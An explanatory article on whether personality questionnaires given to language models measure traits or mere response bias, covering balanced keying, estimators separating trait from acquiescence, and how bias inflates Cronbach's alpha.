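# Response orthogonality in psychometric tests of language models: separating trait from response bias, and how item selection changes a model's profile

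## What do personality questionnaires for language models measure, and what can distort them?

Response orthogonality is the degree to which a psychological test's items set the trait being measured against any tendency to answer toward one end of the scale regardless of content. It matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because researchers give these models personality questionnaires written for people and publish the scores as a profile of the model. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) coined the term in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They compared 56 models with large human samples and traced most of the differences between the models to the tendency to answer toward one end of the scale.

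Interest in such profiles is partly practical. Developers shape how their models come across, safety researchers want to know whether a model tends toward risky choices, and some social scientists use models in place of human survey respondents. Many of the profiles use the Big Five, which describes personality with five traits from academic psychology: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (roughly, proneness to worry and low mood). Other studies measure more than general personality traits. For example, *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gives models Russian-language versions of inventories for anxiety, depression and hostility alongside three general personality questionnaires.

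### Putting a questionnaire to a model

A questionnaire consists of items, each of which is one statement or, in a behavioural task such as a series of lotteries, one choice problem. The items that measure the same trait form an instrument, so one questionnaire can contain several instruments. The Big Five Inventory has 44 items and five instruments, one for each trait.

*The Narcissus Hypothesis* (2025) reproduces a prompt that researchers have used to give this inventory to models. The prompt says that a characteristic may or may not apply to the model, labels the numbers from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), restricts the reply to one of those numbers, and ends with the statement. The statements have the same wording as in the version for people. In *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), which ran the same inventory on models of different sizes, the first item is "I see myself as someone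 who is talkative" and the sixth is "I see myself as someone who is reserved".

Meyer and colleagues opened a fresh conversation for every item, so the model saw only one statement at a time. People taking these tests can remember their earlier answers and keep later ones consistent with them. The model had no access to its earlier answers, so any consistency between them could not have come from copying.

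The researcher then has to turn the reply into a number. With open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download and run, a program can block every output except the permitted digits. With commercial models, researchers usually search the reply text for a digit, which can fail. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave seven instruments to nine models and repeated the request whenever no valid answer came back, but 13.32% of the items still ended without one. DeepSeek-V3.2 left 37.81% of its items blank and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite only 1.94%. On one extraversion instrument, the rate across all nine models reached 35.56%. Some of those blanks are refusals, some are formatting failures, and some are replies that the statement does not apply to an AI. Blocking every output except the digits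 removes the blanks, but it forces a number out of a model that might otherwise have declined to give one.

### From answers to a score

Agreeing that one is talkative points toward extraversion. Agreeing that one is reserved points away from it. The talkative statement is therefore a forward-keyed item, on which a high answer indicates more of the trait, and the reserved statement is a reverse-keyed item, on which a high answer indicates less. Before averaging, the researcher recodes the reverse-keyed answers by subtracting them from 6, so that a high number always means more extraversion. Here are three invented models answering the two items:

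| | Talkative (forward) | Reserved (reverse) | Reserved, recoded | Extraversion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 4 |
| Model B | 2 | 4 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 2 |
| Model C | 4 | 4 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 3 |

Models A and B look like an extravert and an introvert. Model C agreed with both statements and scored 3, the midpoint, as a moderately outgoing person would. If the questionnaire had contained only the talkative item, Model C would have scored 4 and been indistinguishable from Model A.

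Agreeing with both items in one such pair proves little, since many people are talkative with friends and reserved with strangers and might sincerely agree with both. But Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, cites a much starker contradiction, in which models agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert".

How well an instrument exposes this kind of answering depends on its keying proportion, p, the share of its items that are reverse-keyed. At p = 0, every item is forward-keyed and Model C appears extraverted. At p = 0.5, half the items are reverse-keyed and response orthogonality is complete. Real instruments vary across this range. In the published scoring key of the 44-item Big Five Inventory, three of the eight extraversion items and two of the ten openness items are reverse-keyed.

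### Trait, bias and noise

The trait, written θ, is the disposition that the questionnaire is meant to measure. *Personality testing of large language models* quotes a definition of human personality as "a relatively stable, consistent, and enduring internal characteristic" inferred from patterns of behaviour and feeling. For a model, "trait" can have a weaker meaning that leaves open whether the model feels anything. A model has a trait in this sense if it shows the same disposition across different items, framings and tasks.

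Response bias, written b, is a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale, or to pick one labelled option, regardless of content. The best-known form is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements, but a tendency to disagree with everything is also a response bias. In choice tasks, the bias attaches to labels or positions. For example, a model that tends to pick option B will appear risk-seeking if the risky lottery is always labelled B. Lin describes a case from research on moral dilemmas in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the preferences that earlier work had reported.

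Noise is the remaining part of an answer, which follows no pattern across items. Longer questionnaires reduce noise fairly well because random variations cancel in the average. They don't reduce bias if the added items are all keyed the same way. The average of a hundred forward-keyed items still estimates θ plus the full bias, but more precisely than a shorter questionnaire would.

A fourth influence is socially desirable responding, which means answering in the way that is socially approved. Unlike response bias, it depends on the item's content. A model that answers so as to appear pleasant will agree that it is helpful and unselfish and deny that it finds fault with others, just as a sincerely agreeable respondent would. Reverse-keyed items therefore cannot filter out social desirability, and its effect remains in the trait estimate.

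### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the reproducibility of a score, and researchers check it in several ways. Test-retest reliability concerns whether the same respondent gets the same score on a second occasion. For a model this can be nearly automatic, since researchers can switch off the random element in how it picks words, after which an identical prompt should give an identical answer. Internal consistency concerns whether the items of an instrument hang together: do respondents who score high on one item, after recoding, also score high on the others? The usual index is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form it needs only the number of items, k, and the mean correlation between pairs of recoded items, r:

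$$\alpha = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With eight items and a mean correlation of 0.3, alpha is 2.4 / 3.1, or about 0.77. With sixty items and a mean correlation of 0.1, it is 6 / 6.9, or about 0.87. A questionnaire with weakly related items can thus reach a respectable alpha just by being long. The correlations are calculated across respondents, so alpha describes a questionnaire in a particular group and does not describe any single member of that group. Studies that compute alpha for language models generally have to count each model as one respondent.

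Psychologists commonly look for an alpha of at least 0.7, and they usually take a high value to show that the items measure one common characteristic and that their average is a dependable measure of it. Inferring a common characteristic is reasonable, but the formula doesn't identify what it is. If all the items are keyed in the same direction, a general tendency to agree also makes them correlate.

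A score is valid if it measures what its label says it does. Lin uses a demanding criterion from measurement theory, under which a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the system being tested and changes in that attribute cause changes in the score. For a language model, even the first condition is debatable. A model can endorse "I worry about the future", but human worry presupposes a continuing self with something to lose. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) examines whether Big Five inventories describe models appropriately, whether they capture differences between models, and whether the answers reflect internal factors like those behind human personality. Response bias is a narrower threat to validity, which can distort a score even if models do have traits.

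### Response sets in people

Lee Cronbach described this problem in human test-takers in "Response Sets and Test Validity" (1946). A response set is a habit that leads someone to answer differently than they would if the same content came in another format. For example, a student who marks "true" whenever in doubt on a true-false exam will gain points on the true statements and lose them on the false ones, so the score will misrepresent what the student knows if the exam has too many of either. Cronbach's "Further Evidence on Response Sets and Test Design" (1950) added that such habits affect answers most when items are ambiguous or difficult.

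The issue became a public dispute over the F scale, a measure of authoritarian attitudes that Theodor Adorno and colleagues published in 1950. Agreement counted toward authoritarianism on every item. Critics pointed out that the scale could not distinguish authoritarians from people who just tend to agree with sweeping statements. Their remedy was balanced keying, which means writing some items, ideally half, so that agreement counts against the trait and the habit of agreeing cancels out of the total.

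In "Yeasayers and Naysayers" (1960), Arthur Couch and Kenneth Keniston argued instead that the tendency to agree is itself a lasting feature of personality. They measured how much people agreed overall across a large and varied pool of items, and described yeasayers as more impulsive and naysayers as more guarded. If they were right, stability does not distinguish a trait from a bias, because a person's bias can also be stable.

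Leonard Rorer's "The Great Response-Style Myth" (1965) reviewed the evidence and argued that answering styles unrelated to item content had only a trivial influence on personality inventories. In the same year, Jack Block rebuilt the scales of a major clinical inventory with balanced keying and recovered much the same underlying dimensions. Researchers still disagree about whether reverse-keyed items do more harm than good in human samples. But sceptics of response bias had a decent case for people, and the human samples that Meyer and colleagues analysed broadly support them: trait differences outweigh response bias by a wide margin. This evidence comes entirely from people, and there was never a reason to assume that it would carry over to language models.

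### Two profiles from autumn 2026

Researchers still profile models with human questionnaires. In a study published in *Scientific Reports* in November 2026, Sophie Körner and colleagues at Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz gave 70 people and seven chatbots questionnaires on the Big Five, self-esteem and narcissism. According to Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026), the chatbots described themselves as more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic than the people did. Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل يمتلك الذكاء الاصطناعي شخصية؟*, an Arabic report on the same study, gives a correlation of 0.88 between the Big Five results and those of a retest one day later. The researchers considered this comparable to human values, but cautioned that the result reflects patterns in generated answers and does not establish a personality.

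In the Mainz study, the chatbots differed from one another more clearly in their questionnaire answers than in the personality ratings that judges gave their free-form texts. This fits the idea that the questionnaire's rating format creates some of the differences, but the evidence is weak because judges working from short texts may miss real differences.

The other study, by researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China, appeared in *Royal Society Open Science*. Digital Trends reported that the team gave the Big Five Inventory-2, a newer questionnaire with 60 items, to five chatbots: Le Chat, DeepSeek-V3, ChatGPT-4o, Ernie 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All five took it 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, and Le Chat did another 30 runs in French. The models' self-descriptions were stable and flattering. On open-mindedness, this questionnaire's name for openness,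 ChatGPT-4o scored 4.74 out of 5 in English and 4.81 in Mandarin, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.83 and 4.81. Gemini scored as more conscientious and less prone to negative emotion in Mandarin than in English. No model fully matched the human reference group for its language.

Agreeing with every item could not have produced ChatGPT-4o's score of 4.74 for open-mindedness. The Big Five Inventory-2 has six forward-keyed and six reverse-keyed items for each trait, so a model that agreed equally with everything would score exactly 3. To reach 4.74, ChatGPT-4o must have averaged at least 4.48 on the forward-keyed items and at most 1.52 on the reverse-keyed ones, so its answers clearly tracked the content. They could still have tracked social approval, since open-mindedness is seen as desirable. The headline differences between languages are tiny, at 0.07 of a scale point for ChatGPT-4o and 0.02 for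 DeepSeek-V3, and all the scores are within about a quarter of a point of the maximum.

### What a consistent profile leaves open

Most questionnaires lack that balance, so a profile can appear even when the answers don't depend on what the statements say. A program that replies 5 to every statement in the 44-item Big Five Inventory would, after recoding with the published key, score 4.2 for openness, 3.5 for extraversion and for neuroticism, and 3.2 for agreeableness and for conscientiousness. These scores seem to describe someone curious, fairly sociable and a bit anxious, and they would be identical on every retest. Yet the differences between them come entirely from the proportion of reverse-keyed items in each scale.

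Actual models are seldom that crude. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports averages over 20 runs of the same inventory, set beside human data:

| | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
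| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

Giving the same answer to every item could not produce GPT-5's scores. On this inventory, a constant answer above the midpoint puts both openness and neuroticism above 3, and a constant answer below it puts both below 3. GPT-5 scores 4.69 on one and 2.11 on the other, so the content of the items must have affected its answers. It could still have a tendency to agree as well. Suppose a model answers 5 to the talkative item and 3 to the reserved one. It might be an extravert that tends to agree, or it might have no such tendency and be very talkative and moderately reserved. We can't tell which from the two answers, or from the recoded average of 4 that a published profile would show.

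A consistent profile can come from a trait, a response bias, or both. For a group of models, the useful quantity is the bias share, the proportion of systematic variance between respondents that is due to response bias rather than trait. Estimating it requires the separate answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, before they are averaged.

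## How can a trait be separated from a response bias?

To separate the two, a researcher has to assume something about how a trait and a bias combine in a single answer. Meyer and colleagues assume that they simply add up:

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here x is the answer that respondent i gives to item j, and m is the midpoint of the answer scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The keying sign k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed item. The trait θ is in the units of the answer scale, so θ = 4 means one point above the midpoint. The bias b is in the same units, positive for a lean toward agreement and negative for a lean toward disagreement. The last term, ε, is noise.

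Only the trait term contains the keying sign, so reversing an item flips the trait's contribution to the answer but does not change the bias's. For example, a respondent with θ = 4 and b = 0.5 has an expected answer of 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 on a forward-keyed item and 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 on a reverse-keyed item. Real answers are whole numbers, so these are averages over many items.

The equation simplifies a model that psychologists already used for people. *Random intercept EFA of personality scales* (Aichholzer, 2014) gives each item its own baseline and its own trait loading, which is how strongly the trait moves the answer to that item. The bias moves every item by the same amount, whatever its keying. Meyer and colleagues fix every trait loading at +1 or −1 and every baseline at the midpoint. These restrictions make the algebra short enough to do by hand, but they are the part of the approach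 most open to criticism.

### Two averages, two unknowns

Suppose we average a respondent's answers to the forward-keyed items and, separately, the answers to the reverse-keyed items without recoding them. With enough items the noise roughly cancels, which leaves:

$$F = \theta + b \qquad\qquad R = 2m - \theta + b$$

Subtracting R from F removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait. So half the difference gives an estimate of the trait and half the sum gives an estimate of the bias (the hats mark estimates):

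$$\hat\theta = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(F - R) \qquad\qquad \hat b = \tfrac{1}{2}(F + R) - m$$

Here are two invented language models, lettered afresh, on a scale with m = 3:

| | θ | b | Forward mean | Reverse mean, raw | Reverse mean, recoded | Score on a balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Model B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Both models score 4 on the forward-keyed items, so those items alone cannot distinguish them. On the recoded reverse-keyed items, Model A still scores 4 but Model B scores 2. The estimators recover the correct trait and bias for both models. Model A's trait is 3 + (4 − 2)/2 = 4 and its bias is (4 + 2)/2 − 3 = 0. Model B's trait is 3 + (4 − 4)/2 = 3 and its bias is (4 + 4)/2 − 3 = 1.

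The forward mean is θ + b and the recoded reverse mean is θ − b, so the gap between them is 2b. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) had already used this gap, which it called "agree bias", pooling the items for all five traits in a 50-item questionnaire. The gap was about 1.5 for both Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 and 0.6 for GPT-4, which correspond to a b of roughly 0.75 and 0.3. The average gap among about a million people was close to zero. All three models are now old, but the same method can be used on newer ones.

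### Trait and bias in a group of models

Much of the research on model personality compares models, and a difference between two models can come from trait or bias. For example, three models with traits of 2, 3 and 4 and no bias have forward means of 2, 3 and 4 and raw reverse means of 4, 3 and 2. Three other models that all have a trait of 3, with biases of −1, 0 and 1, have forward and raw reverse means of 2, 3 and 4. A researcher using only forward-keyed items would see the same spread in both groups. With both kinds of items, the researcher would find that the correlation between forward and raw reverse means is −1 in the first group and +1 in the second.

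Real groups fall somewhere in between. The constant 2m doesn't affect how the two means vary together, so their covariance across respondents is:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(F, R) = \mathrm{Cov}(\theta + b,\; -\theta + b) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$$

where σ² is the variance across respondents of the bias or the trait. The covariance is negative when respondents differ more in trait and positive when they differ more in bias, and the correlation, ρ, always has the same sign. If trait and bias are independent and noise is negligible, F and R each have a variance of σ_θ² + σ_b². This gives:

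$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2} \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

The last expression is the bias share. A correlation of −0.8 gives a bias share of 10%, zero gives 50%, and +0.6 gives 80%. Meyer and colleagues found negative correlations in people and positive ones in language models for all five personality traits.

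Noise increases the variance of F and R but not their covariance, so it pulls ρ toward zero and the bias share toward 50%. If the trait variance is 0.1, the bias variance is 0.4 and each answer has a noise variance of 1, the true bias share is 80%. The formula gives 78% with 30 items of each keying, but 65% with two. The inventory that Meyer and colleagues used for this test has at least 24 items of each keying per trait, so the distortion there is negligible. The distortion also works against their conclusion, since it makes people and language models look more alike than they are.

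The bias share depends only on how much models differ from each other, so it doesn't show how large their biases are. If every model in a group had a bias of exactly +1, the bias share would be zero, even though every forward-keyed score would be a full point too high. Conversely, a modest spread in bias can produce a high bias share if the models have similar trait levels. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.1 for the trait and 0.3 for bias, the bias share is 90%. This could happen if developers all train their models toward the same pleasant manner. A high bias share means that a ranking of models mostly reflects bias, but we need an estimate of b for each model to know how far off its score is.

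### What makes a test orthogonal

Most published profiles use neither estimator. Researchers recode the reverse-keyed items and average everything, and the result depends on the keying proportion p:

$$\text{score} = (1-p)(\theta + b) + p(\theta - b) = \theta + (1 - 2p)\,b$$

Model B, with its trait of 3 and bias of 1, would score 4 on a test with no reverse-keyed items, 3.6 at p = 0.2, 3 at p = 0.5 and 2 at p = 1. The formula also explains why a program that answers 5 to every item scores 4.2 for openness on the 44-item Big Five Inventory. The program has θ = 3 and b = 2, and p is 0.2 for openness, so the score is 3 + 0.6 × 2.

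Human surveys show signs of the same leftover bias. In *Agree to agree*, Swatton (2024) compared two British surveys of political attitudes that ran at nearly the same time. In the British Social Attitudes survey, agreeing with a statement always counted as left-wing or authoritarian, depending on the scale, while the British Election Study included statements scored in the opposite direction. Respondents to the first survey came out as more left-wing and more authoritarian. Some statements differed between the surveys, so acquiescence may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is in the direction the formula predicts on both scales.

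The word "orthogonality" comes from geometry, where two lists of numbers are orthogonal if multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products gives zero. That sum is called the inner product. Under the measurement model, an instrument with n items has two such lists. The trait loadings are +1 for each forward-keyed item and −1 for each reverse-keyed item, and the bias loadings are all +1. Their inner product is:

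$$n(1-p) - np = n(1 - 2p)$$

In a ten-item instrument with two reverse-keyed items, the number of forward-keyed items minus the number of reverse-keyed items is 8 − 2 = 6. This difference is zero only when half the items are reverse-keyed (p = 0.5). Dividing it by the number of items, n, gives the weight of the response bias in the plain score, so an instrument is fully orthogonal exactly when its plain score contains no bias.

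A test made up entirely of reverse-keyed items has an inner product of −n, so it confounds trait and bias as badly as an all-forward test, with the bias shifting the score in the other direction. Which items count as reverse-keyed depends on how the trait is named. Konstabel, Lönnqvist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring single constructs by single items*, point out that the same person can be described as high in optimism or low in pessimism. Likewise, an all-reverse test of extraversion is an all-forward test of introversion, and renaming the trait can't make the test better. In their abstract, Meyer and colleagues define response orthogonality as the proportion of items on which trait and bias point in opposite directions, which, read literally, would make an all-reverse test the most orthogonal of all. Their analysis, however, in effect accepts that it isn't, since it puts fully reverse-keyed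 instruments at the same end of the range as fully forward-keyed ones.

Thinking in loadings also helps when items are unequal, as real items are. *SIREN* (Navarro-Gonzalez, Ferrando and colleagues, 2025), a paper introducing software that controls for acquiescence, gives an artificial example with four items for one trait. The trait loadings are 0.7, −0.7, 0.7 and −0.7, so the keying is perfectly balanced, and the bias loadings are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. The inner product of the two sets of loadings is −0.07 rather than zero. In the plain score, the bias would have a weight of −0.025, compared with 0.225 if all four items were forward-keyed, so balancing the number of items removes nearly 90% of the bias in this example.

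When items have unequal loadings, two conditions must be met. The plain score is free of bias only if the bias loadings of the forward-keyed items have the same total as those of the reverse-keyed items. The average of the raw answers measures bias without also reflecting the trait only if the trait loadings sum to zero. Navarro-Gonzalez and colleagues emphasise this second condition, and their example meets it but not the first. When all loadings are the same size, both conditions reduce to p = 0.5.

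### Separating trait and bias without a balanced test

The two estimators use the mean of the forward-keyed items and the mean of the reverse-keyed items, but the two sets can differ in size. An analyst with eight forward-keyed items and two reverse-keyed ones can average each set separately, apply the formulas and recover both θ and b. Both quantities are identifiable, meaning the data can determine them, as long as both keyings are present. Orthogonality is a stricter property, and it matters to anyone who reads the plain score without applying these formulas.

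An unbalanced test makes the estimates less precise because the average of the smaller set of items is noisier. With ten items split five and five, the noise variance of the trait estimate is 10% of the noise variance of a single answer. With a split of eight and two it is about 16%, and with nine and one about 28%.

A trait cannot be separated from a response bias without reverse-keyed items. A mean of 4 on forward-keyed items fits a trait of 4 with no bias, a trait of 3 with a bias of 1, or any other pair that adds up to 4. Swatton explains that every correction for acquiescence relies on respondents contradicting themselves, which they have no opportunity to do when all items are forward-keyed. De la Fuente and Abad (2020), in *Comparing Methods for Modeling Acquiescence in Multidimensional Partially Balanced Scales*, note that even a model with a dedicated acquiescence factor should not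 be able to separate acquiescence from the trait when all items point the same way. Swatton's remedy for old surveys is to bring in additional items.

Complete orthogonality removes response bias from the total score, but each individual answer still contains the full bias. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* illustrates this with an instrument in which exactly half the items are reverse-keyed. The scale scores needed no correction, but a statistical model of the individual answers fitted substantially better when it included a factor for acquiescence.

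### The same logic for choice tasks

Researchers who distrust self-descriptions often use behavioural tasks, such as choosing between a safe lottery and a risky one. The formulas for these tasks have to separate a preference for risk from a preference for an option's label.

Suppose each problem offers options A and B, with B scored as 1 and A as 0, so the midpoint is 0.5. A problem is forward-keyed if B is the risky option and reverse-keyed if A is. A respondent who takes the risky option 80% of the time, whatever its label, will choose B in 80% of the forward-keyed problems and 20% of the reverse-keyed problems. A respondent who always picks B will choose it in 100% of both. The estimators give the first respondent a trait of 0.8 and a bias of 0, and the second a trait of 0.5 and a bias of 0.5.

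The same calculation applies to a model that leans both toward risk and toward B. If it picks B in 90% of forward-keyed problems and 50% of reverse-keyed ones, its trait estimate is 0.5 + (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.7 and its bias estimate is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 − 0.5 = 0.2.

Swapping labels works only if nothing else changes with them. In Decisions from Description, one of the tasks Meyer and colleagues used, the position of the risky option depends on whether the lottery involves gains or losses. Many people prefer a sure gain to a gamble but would rather gamble than accept a sure loss. If the risky option is B for gains and A for losses, someone with these preferences will choose A both times and appear biased toward A. The estimate of b for this task may therefore partly reflect real attitudes to gains and losses.

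### When the assumptions fail

That example breaks an assumption behind all the formulas above, that forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items are identical apart from direction. Psychometricians who test humans say bluntly that this rarely holds. Konstabel and colleagues write that for balanced keying to remove acquiescence completely would take "several improbable assumptions", and Navarro-Gonzalez and colleagues call equal bias loadings "generally unrealistic". When an assumption fails, what matters is how far off the estimates are and in which direction.

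Take the respondent from the start of the section, with θ = 4 and b = 0.5. Each row after the first changes one thing about how the answers arise:

| | Forward mean | Raw reverse mean | Estimated θ | Estimated b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.00 | 0.50 |
| The trait moves reverse-keyed items half as much | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| The bias moves reverse-keyed items half as much | 4.5 | 2.25 | 4.13 | 0.38 |
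| Reverse-keyed items are 0.4 points easier to agree with | 4.5 | 2.9 | 3.80 | 0.70 |
| In place of a constant bias, the respondent answers 5 a quarter of the time | 4.25 | 2.75 | 3.75 | 0.50 |
| The respondent treats reverse-keyed items as forward-keyed | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.00 | 1.50 |

When loadings are unequal because reverse-keyed items measure the trait more weakly, part of the trait ends up in the bias estimate. Respondents above the midpoint then seem more inclined to agree than they are, and those below it seem more inclined to disagree. The correlation test also somewhat favors the bias explanation. In the case shown in the table, ρ turns positive once the bias variance exceeds half the trait variance, rather than all of it. But weak items can't make the correlation positive on their own, because F and R still move in opposite directions in a group with no bias.

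When the bias loadings differ, some of the bias ends up in the trait estimate. De la Fuente and Abad simulated this using a statistical model that, like Meyer and colleagues' model, assumes equal bias loadings. The typical error in the estimated bias loadings rose from 0.016 when the assumption held to 0.104 when the loadings of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items differed by 0.2. The error in the trait loadings rose only from 0.036 to 0.048. Swatton adds that the bias loadings of individual items needn't match as long as the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed totals are roughly equal, which is more likely on a long test.

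Differences in how easy items are to endorse can distort both trait and bias estimates. For example, "I sometimes enjoy a quiet evening" is much easier to agree with than "I avoid all company", though both point away from extraversion. If the reverse-keyed items are easier to endorse overall than the forward-keyed ones, every respondent's bias estimate goes up by half the difference and every trait estimate goes down by the same amount. The correlation and the bias share don't change, because the shift is the same for everyone. But a claim that a particular model has a bias of +0.2 may be wrong, because some of that figure could come from item difficulty. Meyer and colleagues list item difficulty among the things their framework leaves out.

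A human comparison group offers a partial check. If people average close to zero bias on an instrument, as they did in Sühr and colleagues' data, its two sets of items are probably about equally easy for people to agree with. This may not hold for a language model, which has no body and might reject "I like to go to parties" for reasons unrelated to introversion.

The measurement model treats bias as a constant shift. *A New Model for Acquiescence* (Plieninger and Heck, 2018) instead proposes that a respondent sometimes answers from the trait and sometimes agrees regardless of it. If so, the trait estimate shrinks toward the midpoint in proportion to how often the respondent agrees this way.

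Balanced keying does not protect against this. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* (Nieto, Garrido and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with ten items, half of them reverse-keyed, on a 4-point scale, so totals run from 10 to 40. A respondent low in the trait who should score 14 scores 24 after simply agreeing with half the items. A respondent high in the trait who should score 36 scores 26, so both end up one point from the midpoint of 25.

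The ends of the scale cause a similar problem. With θ = 5 and b = 1, the equation predicts an answer of 6 to forward-keyed items, but the respondent can only give 5, so the estimates are a trait of 4.5 and a bias of 0.5. If a model answers 5 to every item, its estimated trait is 3, but a trait of 4 with a bias of 3 would produce the same answers. A trait estimate at the midpoint can therefore mean that the model is average or that its answers contain no usable information about the trait, and only the size of the estimated bias indicates which is more likely.

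Misread items, the last row of the table, are the most damaging case. A respondent who overlooks the reversal answers "I am reserved" as if it were "I am outgoing". Nieto and colleagues call this carelessness. For their careless respondents, the estimators give a bias of +1.1 to the one high in the trait and −1.1 to the one low in the trait, so the entire trait is counted as bias. A group of such respondents would have a strongly positive ρ and a bias share near 100%, even though both would result entirely from real differences in trait.

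Language models may misread reverse-keyed items, since they often handle negation poorly. Meyer and colleagues tested this by leaving out the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation, and their correlations barely changed. Misread negations therefore don't explain the result, but a model could still react to an item's topic and miss its direction when the sentence has no "not". Comparing bias estimates across traits would help to distinguish misreading from a general tendency to agree. A general tendency to agree should produce a bias with the same sign for extraversion and neuroticism, whereas misreading would produce a positive bias on traits where the model is high and a negative one where it is low.

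*Improving the Measurement and Understanding of Response Process Heterogeneity by IRTree Modeling* (Merhof, 2024) treats extreme response style, the habit of favouring the ends of the scale, as separate from acquiescence. This habit pushes answers to forward-keyed items and raw answers to reverse-keyed items away from the midpoint in opposite directions, so the trait estimates include it. A mildly extraverted model that answers only 1 or 5 will look very extraverted. Merhof also discusses items for which agreement doesn't rise steadily with the trait. Both very tidy and very messy people could disagree with "I am about as tidy as most people", so the item has no clear forward or reverse keying.

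The bias share formula assumes that trait and bias are independent. Plieninger and Heck list studies that link acquiescence in people to extraversion and impulsiveness, though the findings are inconsistent. Such a correlation does little harm. The estimates for individual respondents don't rely on independence, and neither does the sign of ρ, because the terms that involve the correlation cancel out of the covariance. Only the size of ρ changes. If the bias variance is twice the trait variance and the two correlate at 0.5, the formula gives a bias share of 69% instead of the 67% given by the ratio of the variances. The correlation could also be detected, since it makes the forward means vary more than the reverse means, or less if it is negative.

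A good statistical fit is much weaker evidence that the assumptions hold. Nieto and colleagues simulated acquiescence, carelessness and difficulty in processing reversed statements, then fitted a model with a constant bias for each respondent. The model fitted excellently in every case, but its estimates of the respondents' true trait levels were no better than those of a model that did not correct for any of them.

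## Why can a biased model look reliable?

Cronbach's alpha is high whenever items correlate, and differences in response bias can make forward-keyed items correlate even if the trait contributes nothing. Reverse-keyed items weaken these correlations, so alpha depends on the proportion of reverse-keyed items. The derivation below calculates the size of this effect from the previous section's measurement model. It is not a published result.

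### How bias enters alpha

Before calculating alpha, a researcher recodes the reverse-keyed answers. Recoding turns the trait the right way up, but it also turns the bias upside down:

$$\text{forward: } y = \theta + b + \varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{reverse, recoded: } y = \theta - b - \varepsilon$$

If trait, bias and noise are independent, the covariance of two recoded items across respondents depends on whether their keying matches:

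$$\text{same keying: } \sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2 \qquad\qquad \text{opposite keying: } \sigma_\theta^2 - \sigma_b^2$$

The trait makes every pair of items agree. Response bias strengthens agreement between items with the same keying and weakens it between items with opposite keying.

Alpha depends on the average over all pairs, so we need to count them. Ten items make 45 pairs. If no item is reverse-keyed, all 45 pairs have matching keying. With two reverse-keyed items, 29 pairs match and 16 don't. With five, only 20 match and 25 don't, because each item has four partners with its own keying and five with the other. Let c be the number of matching pairs minus the number of opposite pairs, divided by the total. For these three instruments c is 1, 0.29 and −0.11. For n items in general, with r̄ as the mean correlation between pairs of recoded items:

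$$c = \frac{n(1-2p)^2 - 1}{n-1} \qquad\qquad \bar r = \frac{\sigma_\theta^2 + c\,\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

The trait variance always counts in full, while the bias variance counts with weight c. The table below shows alpha, calculated from r̄, for ten items and two invented groups of respondents. Each group has a total variance of 1. In the biased group, 0.1 of this comes from the trait, 0.6 from bias and 0.3 from noise. In the trait-driven group, 0.3 comes from the trait, 0.05 from bias and 0.65 from noise.

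| Reverse-keyed items out of ten | Biased group: mean correlation | Biased group: alpha | Biased group: share of score variance due to trait | Trait-driven group: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 14% | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 19% | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 29% | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 44% | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 65% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 77% | 0.81 |

With no reverse-keyed items, the biased group has a higher alpha than the trait-driven group (0.96 against 0.84), even though the trait accounts for only 14% of the variance in its scores, compared with 72% in the trait-driven group. An alpha of 0.96 would normally count as excellent, and it correctly indicates that the scores contain little noise, but most of their variance comes from bias.

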